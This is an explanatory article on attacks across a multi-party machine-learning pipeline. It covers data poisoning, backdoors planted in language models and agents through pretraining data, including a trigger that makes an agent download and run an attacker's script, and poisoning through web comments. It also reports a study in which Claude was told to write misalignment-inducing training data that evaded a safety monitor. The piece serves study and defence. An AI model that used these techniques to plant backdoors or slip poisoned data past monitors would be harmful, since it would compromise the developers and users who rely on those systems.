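# Attack Surfaces Across the Machine-Learning Lifecycle When Data Owners, Compute Hosts and Result Receivers Are Different Parties

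## The parties, the stages and what passes between them

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. The result is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values that takes an input such as a chest scan and returns a prediction such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The steps of producing and using a model make up the machine-learning pipeline, and few organisations carry out all of them alone. Data owners often lack the necessary processors, while the parties that have them may have no use for the model. A hand-off is a point where data, code, a model or a prediction passes from one party to another. At a hand-off, the receiver may see more than it should, and the sender may have tampered with what it sends. A system's attack surface is the full set of these opportunities for attack.

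Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, name four roles. The data owner supplies data, and the compute host runs the machines that process it. The model owner holds the rights to the trained model, and the result receiver gets the model or its predictions. They argue that because these roles most likely belong to different entities, the pipeline can be split among parties that mistrust one another and is therefore "left with a broad attack surface". The following sections test that claim for each hand-off between the parties.

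Mo and colleagues attribute weaknesses in the pipeline to its division among different parties, but that cause is in doubt. Other surveys lean the same way as theirs. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, write that more participants mean a larger attack surface. El Mestari, Lenzini and Demirci (2024), in *Preserving data privacy in machine learning systems*, write that worries about confidentiality become minimal if one entity owns all the data and does all the computing. But Mo and colleagues also offer a second cause, which has little to do with ownership. Models are fragile and hard to interpret, so a small malicious change to an input or to the training can do large damage that is difficult to detect. A hospital that built everything in-house would presumably still have that problem if it accepted scans from outside.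 Mo and colleagues also say that organisations divide the pipeline partly for privacy, as when data owners keep their records at home and share only changes to the model, so division can prevent some attacks as well as make others possible.

### Five stages

Data preparation comes first. People collect records, throw out the bad ones and, in supervised learning, label each record with the answer the model should give. Labelling usually takes a lot of human work. The developers then set some records aside for testing and train the model on the rest.

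Training is the stage where the model gets its content. The adjustable values inside it are its parameters, written together as θ. The training program feeds the model a record x, gets a prediction f(x), and compares it with the label y. The loss ℓ is a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, has one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step the other way:

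θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(y, f(x))

This is gradient descent. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the step itself is the update. (Mo and colleagues print the rule with the gradient of f where the gradient of the loss belongs, evidently a slip.)

As an example of the rule, suppose a model predicts θ times x, where θ is its only parameter and starts at 1. If the training record has x = 2 and y = 6, the prediction is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves θ from 1 to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Further steps bring θ towards 3, which gives the correct prediction. Training a large neural network applies the same rule to millions or billions of parameters at once, using batches of data, until the network performs well enough on records held back from training.

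That one step already shows much of the security problem, because the update reveals information about the record and anyone who can alter the record can change the update. Someone who saw the parameter go from 1 to 1.8, and who knew the rule and the learning rate, could work out that x(y − x) = 8. That does not identify the record, but it rules out most of the possible ones. Someone who changed the label from 6 to 60 would have moved the parameter to 12.6 instead.

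Deployment moves the trained model to where it will run. That may be a server that answers requests, or it may be the users' own devices, in which case every user holds a copy of the parameters. In prediction, which the literature usually calls inference, the deployed model takes a new input and returns an answer, and its parameters do not change. Many authors treat deployment and prediction as one stage. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides predictive systems into only a training stage and a deployment stage. Separating deployment from prediction is useful for a pipeline with several parties, because deployment hands over a model while prediction hands over someone's private input and returns an answer.

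Retraining keeps the model up to date as the data changes. The developer usually does this by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the existing parameters on new records. Fine-tuning often changes only the last layers, because the early layers pick up general features, such as edges and textures in images, that new data tends to share. The new records may well come from the model's users, so a party that receives results can also supply training data.

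### Roles, suppliers and a running example

Suppose ten hospitals supply chest scans for a model that detects tumours. They upload the scans to storage that a developer rents from a cloud company, and a labelling firm logs in to view and label them. A supplier provides a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general collection of images, along with the code that loads it. The developer fine-tunes this model on the labelled scans and owns the result. The cloud company's machines train the model and then host it. Six clinics send in scans of their own patients and receive predictions. That makes 20 parties: ten hospitals, six clinics, and one each of labelling firm, model supplier, developer and cloud company.

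Roles and organisations do not match one to one. The clinics are both result receivers and data owners, since every request contains a patient's scan. El Mestari and colleagues therefore distinguish the owners of training data from the owners of inference data. When a model runs on a phone, the phone's owner becomes the compute host. For hosted language models, *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that owns or licenses the model and also runs the machines, a developer that builds an application on top, and an end user. Resellers sometimes relay the traffic between them.

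Besides the four main roles there are suppliers, which recent work covers in more detail than Mo and colleagues did. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of attackers who help one another, lists eight roles. It separates data owners from data providers and model owners from model trainers, and it lists code providers and model providers as distinct roles. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate models and datasets as a user loads them, adds the hub, a site that stores and distributes these files. The developer in the hospital example might well get its pretrained model from a hub and never deal with the supplier.

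The table shows what each party can access without special protection such as a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside.

| Role in the example | What it can read | What it can alter | What it wants protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owners: ten hospitals | Each its own scans | Its own scans, before upload | Patients' scans, and the fact that a given patient is in the training set |
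| Labelling supplier: one firm | Every scan it labels | The labels | Its working methods |
| Model and code supplier: one firm | Its own model and code | The starting parameters and the loading code | Its rights in the pretrained model |
| Model owner: one developer | All scans and labels, the training program, the parameters | The choice of data, the training program, the parameters | The parameters and program from copying, and the model from tampering |
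| Compute host: one cloud company | Everything on its machines, including the clinics' scans and the answers | Everything on its machines | Its machines and its other customers from harmful code |
| Result receivers: six clinics | Each its own scans and the predictions for them | The scans it submits, and any corrections it sends back for retraining | Patients' scans, and the correctness of the predictions |

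Of the parties in the table, the cloud company has the widest access. El Mestari and colleagues explain that a computing facility usually has to decrypt data before processing it, so even data encrypted during upload then sits in readable form on a third party's servers. The table lists what the company could do, even if contracts or laws forbid it to look at the data.

The hospitals and the labelling firm hold much less, and here the division seems to hinder an attacker. A hospital can alter only the images, and the labelling firm only the labels. For backdoors, a kind of poisoning explained below, Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers who cannot change the labels typically need to poison more samples.

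Some wishes in the last column also conflict. The developer wants to keep its program secret, while a hospital or clinic would like to inspect it to make sure it does not leak patients' data. Duy and colleagues find this conflict in services where the provider's model processes other people's data, because users who cannot inspect the program have no assurance that it protects their privacy.

### Kinds of attack

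An attack on confidentiality extracts something its owner wanted to keep secret, such as a patient's scan or the model's parameters. An attack on integrity changes what the model does. A third kind, an attack on availability, slows or stops a service. Mo and colleagues leave out availability attacks because they consider these similar to availability attacks on ordinary software. Vassilev and colleagues include all three.

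Information can leak directly or indirectly. The cloud company sees scans because they arrive on its machines. A clinic never sees a hospital's scans, but it may be able to infer something about them from the model's predictions. El Mestari and colleagues use "confidentiality" only for direct leaks and "privacy" for indirect ones. In their chart of threats, owners of training data face one or the other kind of leak from every party listed: the facility that trains the model, the facility that serves it, the other data owners in joint training, and the model's customers. Owners of inference data face only one threat in the chart, from the facility that receives their inputs.

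Attackers also differ in whether they follow the agreed procedure. An honest-but-curious party follows it but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. A malicious party may depart from it in any way. Under the minimum requirements that Duddu and colleagues set out for each attack, poisoning requires a malicious party, while membership inference and model extraction (both defined below) require only an honest-but-curious customer. Checking whether everyone followed the procedure would catch neither inference nor extraction, because the attacker only sends queries and keeps the answers.

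A supplier that nobody suspects of malice can still deliver a malicious model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) considers a developer who uploads a harmful model on purpose, a respected maintainer whose account an attacker has taken over, and contributors who publish insecure code out of ignorance. The downloaded file can be equally dangerous in all three cases.

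Research on attacks rarely treats every party as a potential attacker. Zhou and colleagues observe that researchers working on encrypted prediction assume a curious provider, while those studying model stealing assume a malicious user and treat the provider as the victim. A defence that passes its tests in one field may never have been tested against the attacker assumed in the other.

An attacker's options also depend on its access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, such as its architecture and parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the answers. (Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and use "gray-box" for anything between that and black-box access.) In the example, the cloud company has white-box access and the clinics have black-box access. A black-box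 attacker learns more from a full list of probabilities than from a label alone. Mo and colleagues report that nearly all attacks that reconstruct training records need white-box access, but that it adds little for membership inference. Duddu and colleagues, however, mark white-box access as an advantage for membership inference.

Four attacks come up repeatedly. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It works because every training record affects the parameters, as the mislabelled 60 did above. In model poisoning, an attacker changes the parameters directly, for instance by supplying the pretrained model.

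Membership inference means finding out whether a given record was in the training data. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a model tends to be more confident about those than about new ones, and an attacker can look for the difference. According to Duddu and colleagues, an attacker can attempt this with a single query that returns only a label, although more queries and fuller answers help. The harm depends on the training set. El Mestari and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting diabetes, where knowing that someone's medical record was in the training data can reveal that the person has the disease.

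Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The attacker sends the model many inputs, then trains a second model on them, using the answers as labels.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker might put a small mark in the corner of some training scans and make sure they are all labelled "no tumour". The model learns to connect the mark with the label but performs normally on unmarked scans, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. In the hospital example, different parties control the training data and the inputs. A hospital can add marked scans to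 the training set, but the backdoor stays dormant until the model is given a marked scan at a clinic.

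## Training data from outside: poisoning and leaks before training

The developer in the hospital example knows which hospital sent each scan. Developers of large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, often know much less about where their data comes from. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses text copied from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Developers later fine-tune the model on smaller datasets that they make themselves or buy from contractors. Partner organisations may also contribute data or, in joint training, send poisoned updates to the model.

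A trainer can inspect the records, but a record does not show why somebody wrote it, and web datasets are too large to read. The largest model in the experiments below trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need around 1,500 years to read them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argues that an outsider could deliberately insert text into web-scale training datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes from that work. The first exploits the fact that some published datasets contain only web addresses, and each trainer downloads the content itself. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. The second route is to edit Wikipedia, which many trainers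 copy. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

How much that matters depends on the dataset. Souly and colleagues equate the 6.5% with about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That would be true only if Wikipedia supplied about 4% of Dolma's tokens. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in a newer version. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because tokens and documents are different units and the mix may have changed between versions. Still, an attacker who can reach only Wikipedia may not reach much of a modern dataset.

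### Why a few records can teach a trigger

A small extension of the one-parameter model from the description of training shows how a backdoor can form. That model predicts θ times x, and clean records bring θ to 3. Now add an input t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and a second parameter φ that starts at 0:

f = θx + φt

The gradient of the squared error with respect to φ is −2(y − f)t. On a clean record t is 0, so the gradient is 0 and φ stays where it is. A poisoned record with x = 2, t = 1 and y = 60 does move φ. It also moves θ, but the clean records that follow pull θ back to 3. With a learning rate of 0.05 and enough clean records in between, n poisoned records give

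φ = 54(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After 22 poisoned records, φ is about 49. For the same x, the model then predicts about 55 with the trigger and still predicts 6 without it, so an accuracy test on ordinary records would not detect the backdoor. The number of clean records does not appear in the formula, so a trainer could add a billion more without weakening the backdoor.

Without a trigger, the damage depends on the share of poisoned records. Suppose a fraction ε of the records have x = 2 and y = 60 but no marker. The best fit is then θ = 3 + 27ε, and the loss on clean records rises in proportion to ε², by about 0.29 with 1% poison and 0.003 with 0.1%.

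Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* that this square law holds for small ε whenever the loss is smooth enough and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. But in their own language models, the relative rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) on clean data was close to Cεᵃ, where a was not a whole number. They propose that rare but informative examples in the data could produce such an exponent. Both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a means that the damage shrinks faster as the share of poison falls, so whether a larger model is damaged more can depend on that share.

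### 250 documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The goal was for the models to write gibberish after the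 trigger and normal text otherwise.

With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. Souly and colleagues judged success by how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and in the successful attacks it exceeded 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was tiny:

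250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter models, a share more than 20 times as large, but the effect was similar.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples when the poison was very dense. The researchers suspect that the number of training steps containing poison also matters, because packing many poisoned samples into each step spreads them over fewer steps. They also report that the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share when they mixed poisoned and clean fine-tuning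 data.

In real networks, unlike in the model with φ, clean text and triggered text share parameters. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three cases to compare, they did not try to explain the difference.

Making a model produce gibberish is also a modest goal for an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests often shows up only after fine-tuning. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

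### Backdoors that survive post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test whether a backdoor survives post-training, and they used a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. This post-training used only clean data: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and command-line tasks with results that a program could check. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the backdoor's effect long after training by rewriting the script.

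Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. (The paths in the experiment were invented.)

With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. The punctuation trigger was much less effective, with rates of 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% on a single attempt. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a 1.8% chance per attempt would produce at least one success in 32 attempts on about 44% of prompts. The actual rate was far lower, so the successes must be concentrated in a small group of prompts.

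Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on matching tasks without the trigger.

The form of the poison strongly affected the result. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, while fake transcripts in which an assistant obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned way of responding but do not contradict a learned "fact".

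A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three sizes, though they ran each condition only once. This does not contradict the result for gibberish. The 250 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, or about 50,000 in total, compared with 420,000 in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The behaviour was also more complicated, and the models had been through clean post-training before the test.

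There is little evidence between those extremes. Hu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model once at each of two lower doses, using the punctuation trigger. The trigger worked on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. More poison is unlikely to weaken the attack, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate at the higher dose to chance. For the file-path trigger, they report no run at this model size between 250 documents and the full dose, so these experiments don't show how many documents that attack needs to reach 92.7%.

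### Poison in the comments

An attacker still has to get the documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, which let outsiders put text on pages they do not own. They estimated the chance that poison aimed at a random page would end up in training data by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of pages in their sample from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, had a comment section.
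- 71.9% of comments placed there survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for form, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%. An attacker would need about 190,000 attempts on random pages to land 250 comments, or about 6,300 on pages with comment sections. At the same rate, landing 500,000 comments would take nearly 13 million such pages.

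These numbers are rough. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into stored copies of pages instead of posting them on real websites. They checked the posting step only on their own test sites, so they may have underestimated protections against automated posting. They also tested only one set of filters. Although they use 250 as the attacker's target, their comments averaged 37.5 words, making them far shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment. Advertisements were useless to the attacker because their text does not appear in the plain text that crawlers collect.

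Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing such comments. The poison had no trigger and favoured one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. At 0.1% poison, this share rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After clean fine-tuning, the rise shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

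### Does size make a model easier to poison?

| Study | Parameters | Amount of poison | Behaviour measured | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Fixed number of documents | Gibberish after a trigger, before post-training | Little change |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% of the same 100 billion tokens | Malicious command after a trigger, after post-training | More successful attacks |
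| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Fixed share of datasets that grow with the model | Preference for a brand, no trigger, before and after fine-tuning | Less of the effect kept after fine-tuning |

The two trends conflict less than they appear to. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' larger models were at least as easy to influence as their smaller ones. With 0.001% poison, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Susceptibility falls with size only after fine-tuning, and most of that drop occurs between 65 and 709 million parameters. Hu and colleagues' smallest model has 600 million parameters, so the two studies barely overlap in model size.

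Where they do overlap, a plausible reason for the difference is that clean fine-tuning never shows the model the trigger, so it does little to weaken the backdoor, just as clean records never change φ. A general preference, by contrast, is part of how the model answers ordinary questions, and fine-tuning changes those answers. That would explain why a preference fades more than a backdoor, but not why it fades more in larger models.

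The variety of the poisoned text may also matter. Graf and colleagues used 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each brand comparison, and at the highest dose their largest model must have seen each pair about 25,000 times. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 different documents on thousands of topics, written by a language model. Repeating a few texts may teach a model those texts more than the claim behind them, and a larger model can memorise more easily, but neither study tested this explanation.

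The poison's format can't be the whole explanation, because fake transcripts mostly failed for Hu and colleagues, while Graf and colleagues used a similar format for their main result. But when Graf and colleagues removed the labels that mark a conversation, the effect on their largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

With the file-path trigger, the success rate on single attempts rose from 0.7% in the smallest model to 10.9% and then 50.9% in larger models. Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look stronger, but did not create this upward trend.

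In extra runs, Hu and colleagues gave each model 50,000 poisoned documents and an amount of clean text suited to its size. The punctuation trigger then worked on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues had found a steady rise with model size when they poisoned a fixed share of the same dataset, but that rise did not appear with a fixed number of poisoned documents. These were single runs, and chance affects the results a lot. Three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained in the same way at the 0.1% dose ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest, which may be right, but none of these studies tested a model above 4 billion parameters after post-training. None changed the goal, the trigger and the variety of the poison one at a time, either.

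### Screening and its limits

Trainers already filter web data heavily, but mostly to remove badly written or useless text, so fluent poison can pass. In the comment study, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments got through the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims about brands survived.

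Screening for harmful content is a different approach. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how an attacker might defeat it. They told a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

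Earlier studies showed that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In one case, the examples were harmless-looking biographical facts. A monitor that checks each record for harmful content can miss harm that arises only from training on many records together.

The test deliberately favoured the attacker by allowing unlimited practice against the monitor, which is only one of several defences at Anthropic. A contractor would not normally get that much practice against its customer's filter. However, Graf and colleagues point out that developers of open datasets publish their filters, so anyone can test poisoned data against them privately.

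Even an imperfect filter may help. In Hu and colleagues' results with the punctuation trigger, cutting the amount of poison by 90% reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 0.8% of prompts in the model used for the comparison. This is more encouraging for the defender than their statement that filters would need to catch nearly everything. However, an attacker can respond to such a filter by planting ten times as many documents, which is easy if the attack needs a few hundred and much harder if it needs half a million.

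Checking where text came from may work better than judging its content. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Trainers could also compare copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. Hu and colleagues have more confidence in checks on the finished agent, such as requiring a person to approve risky commands. Such a check does not depend on finding the poison, but it only protects against harmful actions and would not stop a biased recommendation.

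### What a data vendor can leak

Buying data from a known company avoids some of the uncertainty of collecting it from the web, but it also reveals to that company what data the developer wants, which can be a trade secret. In 2026, hackers broke into the systems of Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers at the time included several leading AI developers.

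The break-in began with software that Mercor used. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP first attacked Trivy, a security scanner. That attack gave the group the login credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026 the group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

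Mercor held personal information about the experts it recruited. Court filings and the hackers' own claims describe about four terabytes of stolen data, including source code, a user database, recorded video interviews and identity documents. The data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and one of those affected filed a class action on April 1. The breach also worried Mercor's customers because, as The Next Web explains, a vendor in its position may know how competing developers choose their data, instruct labellers and plan to train their models.

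Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely without making a public statement. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. By July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and its headline attributed the loss of Meta to the breach.

Mercor acknowledged the break-in, but Nolan describes the exposure of customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. The four-terabyte figure is a claim by Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had Mercor's data and published samples. Nolan could not establish how the gang got the data, and Mercor did not answer specific questions about the gang's claims. None of the three articles mentions tampering with training data, but a thief who had copied a customer's labelling instructions would be better prepared to write poisoned data that passes as normal work.

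LiteLLM was attacked a second time in October 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published a master key in May, then removed the file containing it without cancelling the key. An attacker used the key to release another malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by late October.

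The Mercor case only partly supports the idea that dividing the pipeline creates the danger. A developer that produced all its training data in-house could have installed the same library and lost its own secrets. But sharing a vendor let the damage spread further, because a single break-in may have exposed the plans of several competitors.

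## Training on someone else's computers

A developer that trains every model on its own machines can still be affected by web poisoning, but not by a dishonest outside host, although it may have a dishonest employee. The threat from a dishonest host exists only when somebody hands the work over, so it fits Mo and colleagues' claim best of the threats discussed so far.

In the hospital example, the developer sends the cloud company labelled scans, a training program, settings and a pretrained model, and downloads a finished model some hours later. Even if everything it sent was sound, the developer does not see the training happen.

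### What the host can read and change

| Step | What the host can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the job | Scans, labels, program, settings, starting parameters | Any of these, for example by adding marked scans or substituting a cheaper pretrained model |
| Drawing random numbers | The numbers, which set the shuffling and any random parameters | The numbers |
| Forming batches | Which records go into each batch | The order, choice and number of records |
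| Updating the parameters | Predictions, losses and gradients | The gradients and the learning rate, or whether the update happens at all |
| Keeping logs | Every intermediate version of the model | The reported losses and saved versions |
| Returning the model | The finished parameters | Any parameter |

Without hardware isolation, the host has this access. A host can have reason to misuse it even without ill will toward the client. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists skipped updates, smaller batches and cheaper base models among the ways a host can cheat, and all three save it money.

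*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the order of the records can do serious damage, though it looks like the least dangerous entry in the table. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches.) The one-parameter model shows why. Ten copies of a record with x = 2 and y = 6 pull θ towards 3, and ten copies of a record with x = 2 and y = 2 pull it towards 1. If θ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, training on the first ten and then the second ten ends with θ at about 1.01, while training on the same genuine records in the reverse order ends with θ at about 2.99.

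In the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, one ordering of the training records cut test accuracy by 80 percentage points, to below 11%, while some other results showed drops of less than 2 points. Any client would notice an 80-point drop. A more careful host could plant a backdoor without using any false records, by looking for batches of clean records whose gradients add up to roughly what poisoned records would produce.

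### Why a good test score is weak evidence

The obvious check is for the developer to test the model on scans it never uploaded. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who makes this kind of check. The user specifies the network's architecture, sends out the training data, and accepts the result if its accuracy on private test data reaches a target. The trainer may add poisoned records, change the training settings or even set the parameters by hand, and doesn't need to see the private test data for the attack to work. Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise US street signs but to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. A trigger as simple as a yellow Post-it note worked reliably, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%.

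As with poisoned web data, a test set without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor, however large it is. Test scores are not much better at detecting a host that skips work to save money. Skipping a tenth of the updates might make the model slightly worse, but the developer has no complete run to compare it with.

Some tools search the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for an unusually small change that, when applied to any input, makes the model assign it to one particular class. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) shows that a host can weaken this signal by using a lower learning rate on its poisoned records. When the host used a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models.

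### The bank and the loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical detector can find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. Snoogle keeps a secret key, which it can use to turn any rejection into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

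Suppose the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. Snoogle can then put a backdoor into any classifier with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The classifier checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature, and changes its decision if they do. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagree. It could not use a collection of doctored applications to help it make a new one.

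A bank that holds the weights might find the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues give two other constructions for this case, but they cover far fewer models. One works for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves and then fits a simple model to the result. The other works for a network with one hidden layer of random units. In both, Snoogle runs the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, replacing them with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even if the bank inspects the weights, the training data and the random numbers, it has no efficient way to detect the tampering.

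A hidden backdoor may not be useful, though. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the Fourier construction, someone without the key can find stronger attacks than the key provides. They built a backdoor for deep networks that gives its owner a provable advantage.

### A planted vector

The result holds for networks that satisfy three constraints:

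- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m. Its entries come from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither shrink nor stretch distances by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer first chooses a secret vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. It then randomly draws the rows of the first-layer matrix A so that the entry-by-entry products of each row with z sum to almost zero.

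The row (0.9, −0.4, 1.1, 0.6) and z = (1, 1, −1, 1) have a dot product of 0.9 − 0.4 − 1.1 + 0.6 = 0. The row therefore gives 13.2 for both the input (5, 2, 7, 3) and (6, 3, 6, 4), which is the same input with z added. If every row behaves like this, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for both inputs and the network returns almost the same output. The trainer can produce such a pair, called a collision, from any input by adding z, and it carries out the rest of the training honestly.

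This attack changes the input but keeps the answer the same, so an altered image could pass for the original. Most other attacks that alter an input make a small change to get a wrong answer. Unlike Snoogle, the trainer can't choose the answer.

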